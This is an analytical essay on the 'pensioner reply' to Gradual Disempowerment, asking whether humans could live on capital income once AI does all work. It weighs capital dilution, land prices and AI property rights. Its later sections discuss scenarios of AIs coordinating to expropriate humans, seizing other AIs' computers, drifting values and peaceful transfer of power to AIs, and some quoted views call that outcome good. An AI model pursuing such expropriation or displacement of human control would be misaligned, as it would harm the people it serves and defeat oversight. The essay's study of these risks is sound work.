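# Can humans live as retirees on capital income? The pensioner reply to Gradual Disempowerment

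## The argument that people could live on their investments

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any revolt by machines, as artificial intelligence takes over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* and argued that the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. A common answer, known as the pensioner reply, is that people do not have to work to live well. Retired people already get by without wages, and a whole population might do the same on capital income, meaning the dividends, interest, rent and gains from owning assets. The economist Robin Hanson described such a future in *The Age of Em* (2016), and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has used the argument against the paper.

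### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why societies provide much of what people want. People steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thinking, so a firm or government that lets people starve or riot harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on this dependence than on deliberate steering, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

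In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, which comes mainly from their work. States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and barely tax their citizens, already show that a government that needs its people less can listen to them less.

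If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence fades, and so does the pressure to serve people. Firms and governments that keep employing people out of loyalty fall behind competitors that do not. The argument holds even if every AI system obeys its operators. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, made this point in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarizing the thesis as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

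"Disempowerment" can mean two things. Relative disempowerment means that people keep considerable wealth, perhaps more than they have today, but their share shrinks as AI systems command more of the world's resources and make more of its economic decisions. Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot secure their basic needs, even though the economy looks rich in the statistics. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. AI businesses could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers could stop making things for human customers because humans had become a minor market. Barnett had asked for a similar distinction in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He objected that the term lumped together a world in which humans get less than 1 per cent of income but live very well with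 outcomes that are far worse.

"Gradual Disempowerment" accepts that even with labour's share of GDP heading towards zero, people might still gain from growth "through capital ownership, government redistribution, or universal basic income schemes". Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had no conclusive argument for why humans would fail to capture "some small rent forever", though he thought it would leave them very vulnerable. The pensioner reply therefore does not flatly contradict the paper, but the two sides disagree about how long a comfortable retirement could last and how much it would be worth. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if nobody's living standards fell.

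### Three versions of the reply

Hanson made the argument first, in *The Age of Em*, which appeared more than eight years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. The book assumes that the first cheap human-level AI will consist of brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains that can think and work as the original people would. Employers can run as many copies as they will pay for, and most ems descend from the best few hundred human workers. Competition among the copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of keeping one running. Older machines took over only some tasks, but an em is so similar to a person that if it is better at any job, it is probably better at nearly all of them. As a result, Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), "all humans must retire, though collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast".

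In Hanson's scenario, humans are rich because of what they already owned. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib in June 2016, quotes the central passage, which says that ordinary humans "originally owned everything from which the em economy arose" and could hold on to real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. Hanson calls the resulting retirement "a reasonable hope", which is weaker than a prediction. He also assumes that the economy doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so even a very small holding would be enough if it kept pace. Caplan finds this growth rate far-fetched, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate.

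This scenario is an awkward model of retirement because it may be so short. Hanson told MIT IDE that the em era might last only a year or two, after which something else may happen, "I know not what". An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, but a human of forty could need an income for decades afterwards, and Hanson doesn't explain where it would come from. His word "collectively" also leaves open how the wealth would be divided among people, and he advises making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs.

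Barnett made his version of the argument in reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In late January 2025, he commented under Kulveit's post of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that humans and AIs with different goals could trade to the benefit of both. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to offer once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that under the rule of law people can own land, businesses and financial investments as well as their own labour, and can exchange these for goods and services. He compared them to today's retirees, who "live off savings, government welfare, or investments".

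That list includes both dividends, which come from owning something, and welfare payments, which a government chooses to make. The concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* is what governments will choose once they no longer need their citizens. Barnett later gave a longer list of incomes for "biological humans": charity, welfare, help from family, interest, dividends, asset sales, and some jobs, such as childcare, where customers would want a human. Only the interest, dividends and asset sales are capital income. The rest depends on other people's goodwill or preferences, or on politics.

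Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument most fully in *Life after work*, an October essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour. They expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly to below what a person needs to survive, while living standards rise sharply. They reason that the goods workers used to make will still get made, and that firms can then multiply output by adding AI workers, of whom there could eventually be trillions. Somebody must receive the resulting income. They treat a tenfold rise in GDP as a very conservative guess, and conclude that even a small amount of capital, such as the house or retirement account most families already own, will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They admit that people who own next to nothing could starve, but consider the risk small in rich democracies, where they expect welfare spending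 to grow.

The essay's precedent is child labour. Farm families once needed their children to work from about the age of five. Machines made the families richer, parents stopped sending children out to earn, and societies came to think of childhood as a time for school and play. The children are a good example of a group that lost its economic use and lived better afterwards. But they lived on the earnings of parents who loved them and still had jobs, so the precedent gives much less reason to think that everyone can stop earning at once.

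A harder problem is who owns the AIs. *Life after work* describes humans as a tiny elite, each with what amounts to "an army of tireless servants". In his own comments, Barnett also describes biological humans as "akin to elderly retirees", but the AIs around them are full participants in society, with their own goals and social lives, rather than an underclass serving human owners. If the AIs are property, what they produce belongs to their owners. But if they are free agents who keep what they earn, human investors get only a return on the capital they supply, and the "somebody" who receives the new income may not be human.

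### The premises

Neither Hanson nor Barnett lists the parts of the argument, but a list is useful because critics attack different parts.

1. Humans own most of the world's capital at the time when AI takes over the work.
2. That capital keeps earning enough to live on as the economy changes.
3. Courts and governments, or whoever holds power by then, go on enforcing the owners' claims.
4. People who own little or nothing receive transfers.
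5. Ownership gives real control over what firms and governments do.

The first three premises would make humans as a group comfortable, and the fourth extends this to individuals who enter the period with nothing. These four are enough for the modest claim that people could live well without wages. The stronger claim that humans would stay in charge also requires the fifth.

I expect few people to dispute the first premise, at least as a description of the starting point. People and human institutions own nearly everything today.

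Humans could be disempowered in relative terms, with a smaller share of total income, and still have enough to live on in absolute terms. Suppose that total income grows by a factor *g* and that humans, who now receive practically all of it, end up with a share *s*. Their combined income is then *s* × *g* times what it is today. With the tenfold growth of *Life after work*, humans would on average be no poorer if their share fell to 10 per cent. With hundredfold growth, it could fall to 1 per cent. But this is an average over a very unequal population, and it assumes that the things people need do not become more expensive relative to everything else. If AI businesses bid up the prices of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, humans would need a larger share to break even.

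Growth alone does not determine *s*. Beren Millidge argues in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that newcomers would steadily dilute the original owners' share. Hanson and Barnett both hope that enforcement would come from a legal system that AIs would have their own reasons to keep.

Hanson and Caplan already disagreed about the fifth premise in 2016, and only Caplan's picture of the em era depends on it. Hanson had called humans "marginalized" in that era. Caplan objected in the Econlib review that this was a bizarre word for people who own most of the world's assets. He argued that they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that robots would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. When a reader supposed in the comments that humans would control the ems, Hanson suggested considering how much "control"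 stockholders have over public firms today.

### What Barnett concedes

Barnett does not need it either, because he does not expect humans to stay in charge. In a comment on Millidge's essay, he agreed with nearly all of its main points and said that the disempowerment of humanity is probably inevitable, even if AI develops slowly and peacefully, and even under strict rules meant to control it. He disagrees with Millidge and Kulveit about whether this would be bad.

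Barnett's main analogy is the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the industrial revolution. Most people do not regret this, and Barnett's comments under Kulveit's post give two reasons. Economic growth is not zero-sum, so individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer as their class declined. And everyone else, whose interests also mattered, gained. Barnett thinks that AIs may likewise be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that people should let them pursue their own goals peacefully and within the law, as parents let children grow up. He has also called the boundary around the human species arbitrary, and writes that a tribe of hunter-gatherers might have seen the arrival of agriculture as a threat to everything that mattered.

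This argument depends heavily on disempowerment being peaceful, and Kulveit pressed Barnett on that point in 2025 in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He cited a comment from about two years earlier in which Barnett described the story of AI doom he found most likely. In that story, humans retire because their labour is no longer worth much, hand over power while keeping the titles, and lose out when the AIs' values drift. Barnett had then called this outcome "very bad". He replied to Kulveit that the story was still his best guess at how things might go wrong, but that he should have separated violent disempowerment, in which AIs seize power by force, from the peaceful kind, in which people transfer it through legal and economic processes. He expects the peaceful kind to be good or at least neutral.

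Another commenter then asked about AIs lawfully and nonviolently buying up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people cannot feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whoever caused it, but thought it unlikely because automation would create such abundance. That seems to me the right answer for him to give, but it means that legality and consent are not enough to ensure a good outcome, and that his moral case depends on a forecast about human living standards.

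Under Millidge's essay, a reader asked whether Barnett was proposing "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over", and if so, whether the reader could have all Barnett's stuff. Another comment argued that anyone who adopts the winners' values will approve of their victory, but that this is true of any winner and does not make the winners care about the people they replaced. This is an incomplete objection to Barnett's ethics, because he says that the new beings may matter morally, not that power as such deserves approval. They could matter morally whether or not they treat humans well. The comment is a much better objection to taking comfort from his ethics, because a person can accept that AIs have interests worth respecting and still want to know whether humans will receive their investment income.

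Barnett also has a financial stake in automation. *Life after work* ends by stating the company's goal of bringing about full automation as soon as possible and inviting readers to apply for a job. Barnett acknowledges this stake, but answers that he held his core views on AI risk, and argued for them publicly from at least 2023, before he could make much money from them. Kulveit suspected that the company's optimistic case leaves out its writers' real moral view, that it would be no great loss if AIs replaced humans.

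Barnett has said, however, that he feels much more loyalty to the people now alive than to the human species as a line of descent, and he defends faster AI development largely by arguing that it would bring medical advances in time to save them. But if the people now alive are the ones who count, it matters a great deal whether their shares, houses and pension funds would support them.

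## Would human owners keep their share of a growing economy?

The second premise, that human-owned capital keeps earning enough to live on, could fail even if the courts protected every owner. People would keep everything they had, but most new wealth would go to others, diluting the human share of the total. Millidge thinks this dilution would happen even if humans owned all the capital when the change began, and his essay uses the history of the landed aristocracy to explain why.

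### How the landowners fell behind

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, held by a small class of landowners who also controlled politics. When canals, railways and factories came to need large investments, the landowners had most of the money and were well placed to own the new economy, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, and in some countries an irrelevant one. Revolutions explain part of this, but Millidge points out that the decline happened peacefully in many places.

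Millidge first points to the kind of capital people owned. Factories were riskier than farmland, but they earned much more and could expand much faster, so people who began with little overtook landowners. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems. Moving old wealth into them would be costly, and owners would struggle to judge which to buy.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the present-day example of an ordinary house in Kansas City, which plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Its value comes from an ageing building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less after automation. Barnett and his colleagues counted the family house among the assets that could pay for a comfortable retirement. If Trammell and Patel are right,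 a retirement account full of shares is much safer than a house, because company dividends should rise.

Buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list, may not spare investors from having to pick the right assets. The lists consist mainly of large, established companies, and Millidge argues that most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from newcomers. No fund holds a piece of every startup, even in Silicon Valley alone. A pension fund can invest through venture capital firms, but middlemen take a cut at every step. Some newcomers hardly need investors. Many early industrialists took a small loan to buy one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits. Trammell and Patel add that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of proprietary technology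 and similar assets, which outsiders find hard to value.

Even when humans supply the money, they will not get everything it earns. A landlord could charge a tenant farmer almost the whole surplus because both knew roughly what the field would yield. A landlord who rented land to a factory owner did not know how much the site was worth to the factory owner and had to compete with other landlords, so the factory owner kept a profit that he could invest. Millidge calls this value leakage, and expects AI agents that can own assets to benefit from it in the same way. The new owners then earn returns on whatever leaks out, so the losses compound.

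Readers of the essay disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and mostly British ones. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people. One commenter cautiously guessed that 1 per cent of Europeans had lived off land. At even a tenth of that share, over 700,000 Europeans would live off land today, which the commenter doubted.

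Nobody in the discussion had figures on what became of these families. Millidge thinks many of their descendants live no worse than they would have without industry, since they have modern medicine and can travel easily. That is encouraging for the pensioner reply, but heirs who lost their rents could take jobs, an option that retirees in an automated economy would not have.

### How fast a share can shrink

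Millidge writes that even a 1 per cent leak would shrink the old owners' share geometrically. He guesses, without giving data, that established owners today capture less than half of all new value. Their share would shrink much faster with a large leak than with a small one.

Suppose the economy doubles each round and humans start with all the wealth. Each unit of capital then makes one unit of new value per round. If a fraction *λ* of the value made by human capital leaks to other owners, who reinvest all of it, human wealth grows by a factor of 2 − *λ* per round while the economy grows by a factor of 2. After *n* rounds, the human share is (1 − *λ*/2)ⁿ.

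| Leak per round | Human wealth after ten rounds (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 974 | 95% |
| 10% | 613 | 60% |
| 50% | 58 | 5.6% |
| 50%, and humans spend half of what they keep | 9.3 | 1.4% |

With a 50 per cent leak, humans end up about 58 times richer but own just over a twentieth of the economy. Their share takes about 138 rounds of doubling to halve if the leak is 1 per cent. Millidge is right that any steady leak compounds, but one that small might not matter to anyone now alive unless the economy doubled very quickly.

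In the bottom row, retirees also have to spend part of their returns, while a rival owner that needs no food or housing can reinvest everything. Human wealth still grows ninefold, but the human share falls to a quarter of what it would have been without the spending.

### Cheap goods and scarce land

Whether dilution hurts anyone depends on what people want to buy. AI should make many things cheaper, including software, manufactured goods and probably much of medicine. If their prices stay flat or fall, someone with 58 times the wealth can buy at least 58 times as much of them, however much richer others have become.

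Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. If its price rises in step with the economy in the illustration, it becomes 1,024 times as expensive, and humans with 58 times their original wealth can buy only 5.6 per cent as much land as before. The same would be true of energy if its supply could not keep up. People need both to eat. If AI businesses bid up these scarce resources, as "Gradual Disempowerment" warns, humans could become unable to afford food even though their wealth had grown on paper and nobody had stolen any of it.

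Dilution would not force out people who already own the land they live on, as long as they don't sell it and can pay any taxes on it. Farmland is also cheap now. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People with money to spare could therefore insure against this danger by buying land now, though few are likely to think of it.

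The danger also seems some way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5 per cent of world income, with few signs of a rise. They presume this share would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but think it could stay low for a long time before that. But by the time land and energy become the main constraint, dilution would also have had the most time to reduce human owners' shares. Millidge expects living standards to rise during a transition of many decades or even centuries. He leaves open whether AIs would then price humans out of energy or find it easier to expand elsewhere.

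### Could AI look after its owners' money?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that humans would lose their share. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit's paper, he argues that human owners would not have to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. This answers much of Millidge's case. A landlord advised by an expert on factories would have charged more for the site and might also have bought a share of the factory. Trammell and Patel also expect that, in the long run, people who spend the same amount on AI investment advice will get equally good advice.

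Davidson then asks where an AI would get money of its own. If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital. If AIs earn wages, it is quick to build more computers and run more AIs on them, so competition may push their pay down to their running costs, as Hanson expects for ems. An AI would then spend all its pay on computing power and have nothing left to invest.

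One critic replied in the comments that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size or their network of users, and some AIs could do the same. Davidson's side answered that AI wages probably wouldn't exactly equal running costs but might come pretty close. This concession does little to weaken the argument about ownership, because if the surplus is small, little wealth would pass from humans to AIs.

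It does much less to protect people from rising resource prices. An AI with no savings still spends its whole income on computing power and electricity, so it bids against people who need electricity for other things. The critic compared humans to monkeys, which aren't safe from us just because human populations might grow until everyone lives at subsistence level. The reply was that nobody runs the human economy to supply monkeys, whereas humans with all the disposable income would remain the customers, and companies would build chips only to the extent that it served those customers. That is a good answer if AIs are tools, but AIs that work independently and pay for their own upkeep would be customers too.

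### Who can buy shares in AI companies?

A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that, even with an AI adviser, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The commenter suspected that this was a mostly unintended effect of consumer protection law and of rules that discourage companies from listing on a stock exchange.

The public can now buy shares in two of those three companies. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI and then listed in June 2026 (Ruwitch 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It set aside up to 20 per cent of the offered shares for retail investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). According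 to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026), index funds and workplace retirement plans should give many more savers a stake over time. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

The barrier came down for these two companies, but late. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion when it filed to go public in June. It was worth $1.5 trillion by the time trading began, according to *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (AP, 2026). Savers who had to wait for the listing missed that rise of more than half, along with all the growth before it. This fits Millidge's point about index funds.

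Trammell and Patel suspect that such delays will get worse. A company accepts the cost of listing to reach more investors, and if a few people held nearly all the wealth, reaching everyone else's savings would not be worth that cost. But they also think AI could help ordinary investors by making it easier to pool small savings or to value private companies.

Davidson's side also answered the complaint about access by arguing that the law keeps AIs out of private investments at least as firmly as it keeps humans out, and that humans could qualify much more easily as accredited investors, who can legally buy unlisted shares. The critic suggested that AIs working inside the most successful firms could copy themselves and build on their position. But people with the same access would have AI help too, so it is hard to see why they would fall behind. The barriers therefore seem to favour rich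 humans over other humans more than they favour AIs over humans.

### If humans own all the machines

Trammell and Patel consider the case where this protection is complete. At present, production requires both capital and labour. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when owners accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. They say this is why capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines remain useful however many there are, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100 per cent.

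Millidge's newcomers would then no longer be a separate class. Today much of the gain from a fast-growing firm goes to its founders and early employees, who often weren't rich before. If the founder is a machine, its owner gets the founder's gain as well. Humans as a group lose nothing, but the distribution among them depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Patel expect the richest and most patient savers to keep pulling further ahead.

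The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that this conclusion follows easily from the premises, but that the essay simply assumes the most doubtful one, that humans remain the main owners. If AIs may own capital, he argues, those instructed to seek the best returns will get them, and AIs will end up owning everything. He thinks AIs will find it very difficult to do business if they may not own capital.

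The second half of his argument is weak. Trading software already buys and sells on its owners' accounts without owning anything, and a much more capable system could presumably do the same. But Trammell and Patel's reasoning strongly supports the first half. They conclude that, in the long run, wealth goes to those who start rich, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves to keep doing so. They also remark that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. An AI with property and few wants would meet every condition except starting rich, and would meet them better than any retiree. Even if it invested no better than a retiree, its wealth could grow faster because it could leave its returns unspent.

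The answer therefore depends on whether AIs own assets themselves or act faithfully for human owners. Davidson sees no competitive pressure towards AI ownership, since people can compete by letting their AIs make as much money for them as possible without supervision. One of Millidge's readers wrote that having faithful AIs would be like aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also having that percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Real aristocrats never had that, which is a good reason to think the aristocracy's history does not settle the question.

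Davidson can imagine two ways human owners would still lose out. The law could grant AIs wages and property, or AIs could manage money in people's names while serving them badly. When he tried to make the strongest version of Kulveit's argument, he described a society that gradually comes to accept AIs spending a growing part of the economy on their own projects.

Human owners' share of the economy is more likely to shrink under Barnett's version of the pensioner reply than under Davidson's, because Barnett's AIs would be free to invest what they earned. Barnett's version therefore depends on growth keeping the retirees comfortable and on land and energy staying affordable.

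## Would the property of people who no longer work be protected?

Human owners could also lose what they already have through expropriation, whereas dilution leaves their holdings intact. Expropriation can be open seizure or something less visible, such as special taxes, inflation or a change in the rules. The third premise of the pensioner reply is that whoever holds power will keep enforcing people's claims after those people stop doing any useful work.

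### Why retirees are safe today

In a 2025 comment on Kulveit's post, Barnett argued that the rest of the world could already easily kill any individual and take their possessions. Few people worry about this, because they live in a society that enforces laws against murder and theft. Barnett thinks similar laws could protect humans from AIs that were collectively far stronger. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats.

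Barnett's comparison shows that weakness alone doesn't get a person robbed. But "the rest of the world" consists of billions of people who uphold the law for strangers partly because they also need it to protect them from each other. AIs would need a similar reason to uphold it for humans.

Hanson thinks people have economic reasons, as well as sympathy, not to rob retirees. Robbing them, he writes in *The Age of Em*, would threaten the stability of the legal, financial and political world on which everybody relies. In a blog post, *Retiring Humans*, he describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only sympathy stops everyone else from killing retirees, or invading Mexico, and taking their stuff.

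Hanson had made a similar case years earlier in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), where he compared living among robots vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell there, so what the inhabitants want matters much less than whether they respect property. Hanson's post adds the condition that the robots use the same law with humans as they use to keep the peace among themselves. The book has a similar condition, that ems and humans rely on the same or closely connected systems. Caplan quotes the book's condition in his Econlib review and calls the argument much weaker than it looks, and the argument does depend almost entirely on that condition.

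### Giving AIs something to lose

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Barnett's company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the condition might hold because AIs that owned property would be reluctant to undermine the security of property in general. He defended the idea in a February 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Under his proposal, AIs with lasting goals would be free to earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares or bonds. Humans would not own the AIs, but could still own land, chip suppliers or the companies that build AIs.

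Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had already made a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law each side would do best by disabling the other, and that rights to property and contract would let the two sides trade repeatedly instead. Assadi says their version assumes that AIs will still want to hire people. His own version allows humans to be "pure rentiers", who live entirely on what they own. It goes like this:

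1. Secure property makes it worthwhile to work, invest and trade. Alaskans own roughly $1 trillion of property, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. One reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear being next.
2. AIs that own property would have the same fear. If the most capable AIs robbed humans, less capable ones would notice.
3. An AI that is useful now will eventually become obsolete, but will still own whatever it has saved. It would then be in the same position as the humans, so it has reason to oppose a rule that lets the useful rob the useless.
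4. An AI that never expected to become obsolete would still employ or trade with weaker ones. If it robbed humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay, and the gain might not be worth the trouble.

For the first step, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. Russian industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. The seizures also threatened nearly every owner in the country, and taking property from only one group might do much less damage.

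The interviewer on AXRP, Daniel Filan, raised a version of this problem, in which AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered with the third step, that those who produce now will later be idle owners themselves. Filan also noted that an AI could run copies of itself on computers taken from weaker AIs, which makes robbery more tempting than it is among people. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and the two agreed that it was an open question how well the computers could be defended.

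Filan's best example was how people treat pigs. If people strongly feared setting a bad precedent, those who expect to live alongside more capable AIs should hesitate to eat animals. In his experience, people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but most of them are not. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most humans have never thought about how AIs might copy their behaviour, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs are coming. This explains the general public's behaviour fairly well, but not that of people who work on AI risk, most of whom eat meat despite having thought about the issue a great deal.

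The argument also needs several conditions to hold:

- There are many kinds of AI, with different levels of ability, and most expect to become obsolete.
- No single AI, or closely coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and can do without it.
- AIs join the human property system early, while they still have to work with people.
- They don't hate humans.

Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves very rapidly without needing more chips. He accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI that surpassed everyone else in this way. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or slavery would be about 5 to 10 per cent even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

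### Taking part of it

Human owners could lose a great deal without being wiped out or enslaved. Assadi's main historical example is US policy towards American Indians. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which he thought would need perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would then acquire the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi told AXRP that this plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. If so, it might be rational for a self-interested AI to take most of what humans own, provided it left them enough to get by.

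The Cherokees took up modern farming and adopted a system of government similar to the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land. Assadi considers this a serious mistake, because it gave other tribes little reason to trust American offers and made the wars with them worse. But the Cherokees had joined the system, as his proposal recommends, and they lost their land anyway. The seizure also didn't make white landowners stop trusting their own titles.

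Filan worried that one such mistake could lead to others. He imagined that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate humans, and that once one had done it, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would try is 39 per cent. Assadi suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system. They could still fail, as the US government failed to keep settlers off Cherokee land despite having good reasons to do so.

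Assadi also points out that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the Mongols dropped a plan to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture. But the Spanish kept the Aztec nobles because it made Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols spared the Chinese in order to tax them. These examples are not very reassuring, because the conquered people were useful to their conquerors and retired humans would not be.

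### Would AIs ever be in the same position?

A commenter under *Retiring Humans* doubted that robots would fail to coordinate against people, because there is "a pretty clear characteristic to coordinate around". AIs could agree to take property only from biological humans. Since no AI could become a biological human, none would have to fear that its own property would be taken next.

Assadi responds to this kind of worry by arguing that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideologies or from threats made as a deterrent. He adds that future conflicts might just as well be between mixed groups of humans and AIs, and that denying AIs any rights would itself push them into a single camp. These are decent reasons not to expect a war, but weaker reasons not to expect a law that applies only to humans, because AIs could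 pass one without fighting anybody.

Today's retirees are much harder to single out. Young people could vote to take old people's savings, but most hope to retire themselves, and many love their parents. In an online discussion of human property rights, one commenter gave these two reasons and a third, that it is hard to organise against older people, who already hold a lot of power. The commenter thought only the third would protect humans from AIs, and not for long.

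Hanson concedes in *The Age of Em* that ems don't expect to become human, but says that retired ems are vulnerable in similar ways to humans. Assadi likewise relies on AIs becoming obsolete. On AXRP, he was careful not to put much weight on the comparison with human retirees. He wondered whether AIs might want to stop working and enjoy their money, but agreed with Filan that a company building an AI to work would rather it didn't want to stop.

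Young people have a reason to protect retirees' property because they will be old themselves if they live long enough. AIs have less reason to do so, because an outdated AI might be upgraded and go on working. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan answers that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas evolution did not design human brains that way. If upgrades work well for AIs and badly for humans, few AIs will ever live on their savings.

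The answer depends mainly on whether AI owners would need the same rules that protect humans. If many AIs expect to live on past earnings, they would benefit from a rule that protects owners who don't work. If they expect to keep working, they would need rules that protect working owners but could do without protection for retirees.

This creates an awkward choice for the pensioner reply. In Davidson's version, AIs own nothing. That keeps the income in human hands, but the AIs have no property of their own to protect, so human owners would depend on them remaining obedient. Assadi wants AIs to own property, partly because he expects later AIs to drift away from the values of the first ones. His version gives humans some protection if that happens, but AIs eventually control most of the property. He thinks they will do so more or less whatever people decide, unless nobody builds them.

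### Who enforces the claims?

Kulveit objected in February 2026 that economists usually take secure property for granted. In practice, he argued, a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. It has value only if the state can identify people who break the rules and is able and willing to stop them by force. Communist, colonial and other despotic governments have repeatedly taken property from its owners. Anyone who assumes that human property will stay secure is therefore also assuming something about who will govern.

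Assadi could accept all of this, since his argument is about why powerful AIs would want such enforcement. It is a bigger problem for Davidson's claim that humans will simply continue to own capital. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit told Davidson that the state would become "more load-bearing" once people lived on capital or taxes. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but pensioners who lose their pension may starve.

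That is a good answer, but it is about how much a theft would hurt, not how likely one is. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing everything adds up to about one in three over a 40-year retirement. Workers could recover from such a loss if it came early enough, but people in a fully automated economy could not, because they would have no skills they could sell.

Kulveit also described how people can keep the title to something but lose the use of it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its forerunners have since about the 13th century, but the king now has very little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter in the *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discussion objected that the monarchy did not lose this power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. British monarchs still live very comfortably,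 though, which is all the modest version of the pensioner reply requires.

### Losing property within the law

A government could also ruin human owners with a tax that applies equally to everyone. In the same online discussion of property rights, a commenter imagined AIs as radical Georgists, who want to tax the value of land. The commenter's flat could hold several hundred server racks, and a tax based on that use would be far more than a retired human could pay. Another commenter replied that people could hold index funds, which grow with the economy, and that a land tax should ideally rise more slowly than the funds unless land was especially scarce. AIs also wouldn't want to use taxes to push out other owners, because the same method might later be used against them.

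The seriousness of the danger depends on dilution. Suppose a retiree has investments that pay $5,000 a year and a plot of land worth $100,000, taxed at 1 per cent, or $1,000 a year. If the economy doubles ten times and the price of the land rises in proportion, the annual tax grows to $1,024,000. If dilution takes 10 per cent of the investments' gains in each doubling, they end up paying about $3.1 million a year, and the retiree can easily afford the tax. If it takes 50 per cent, they pay only about $288,000, less than a third of the tax.

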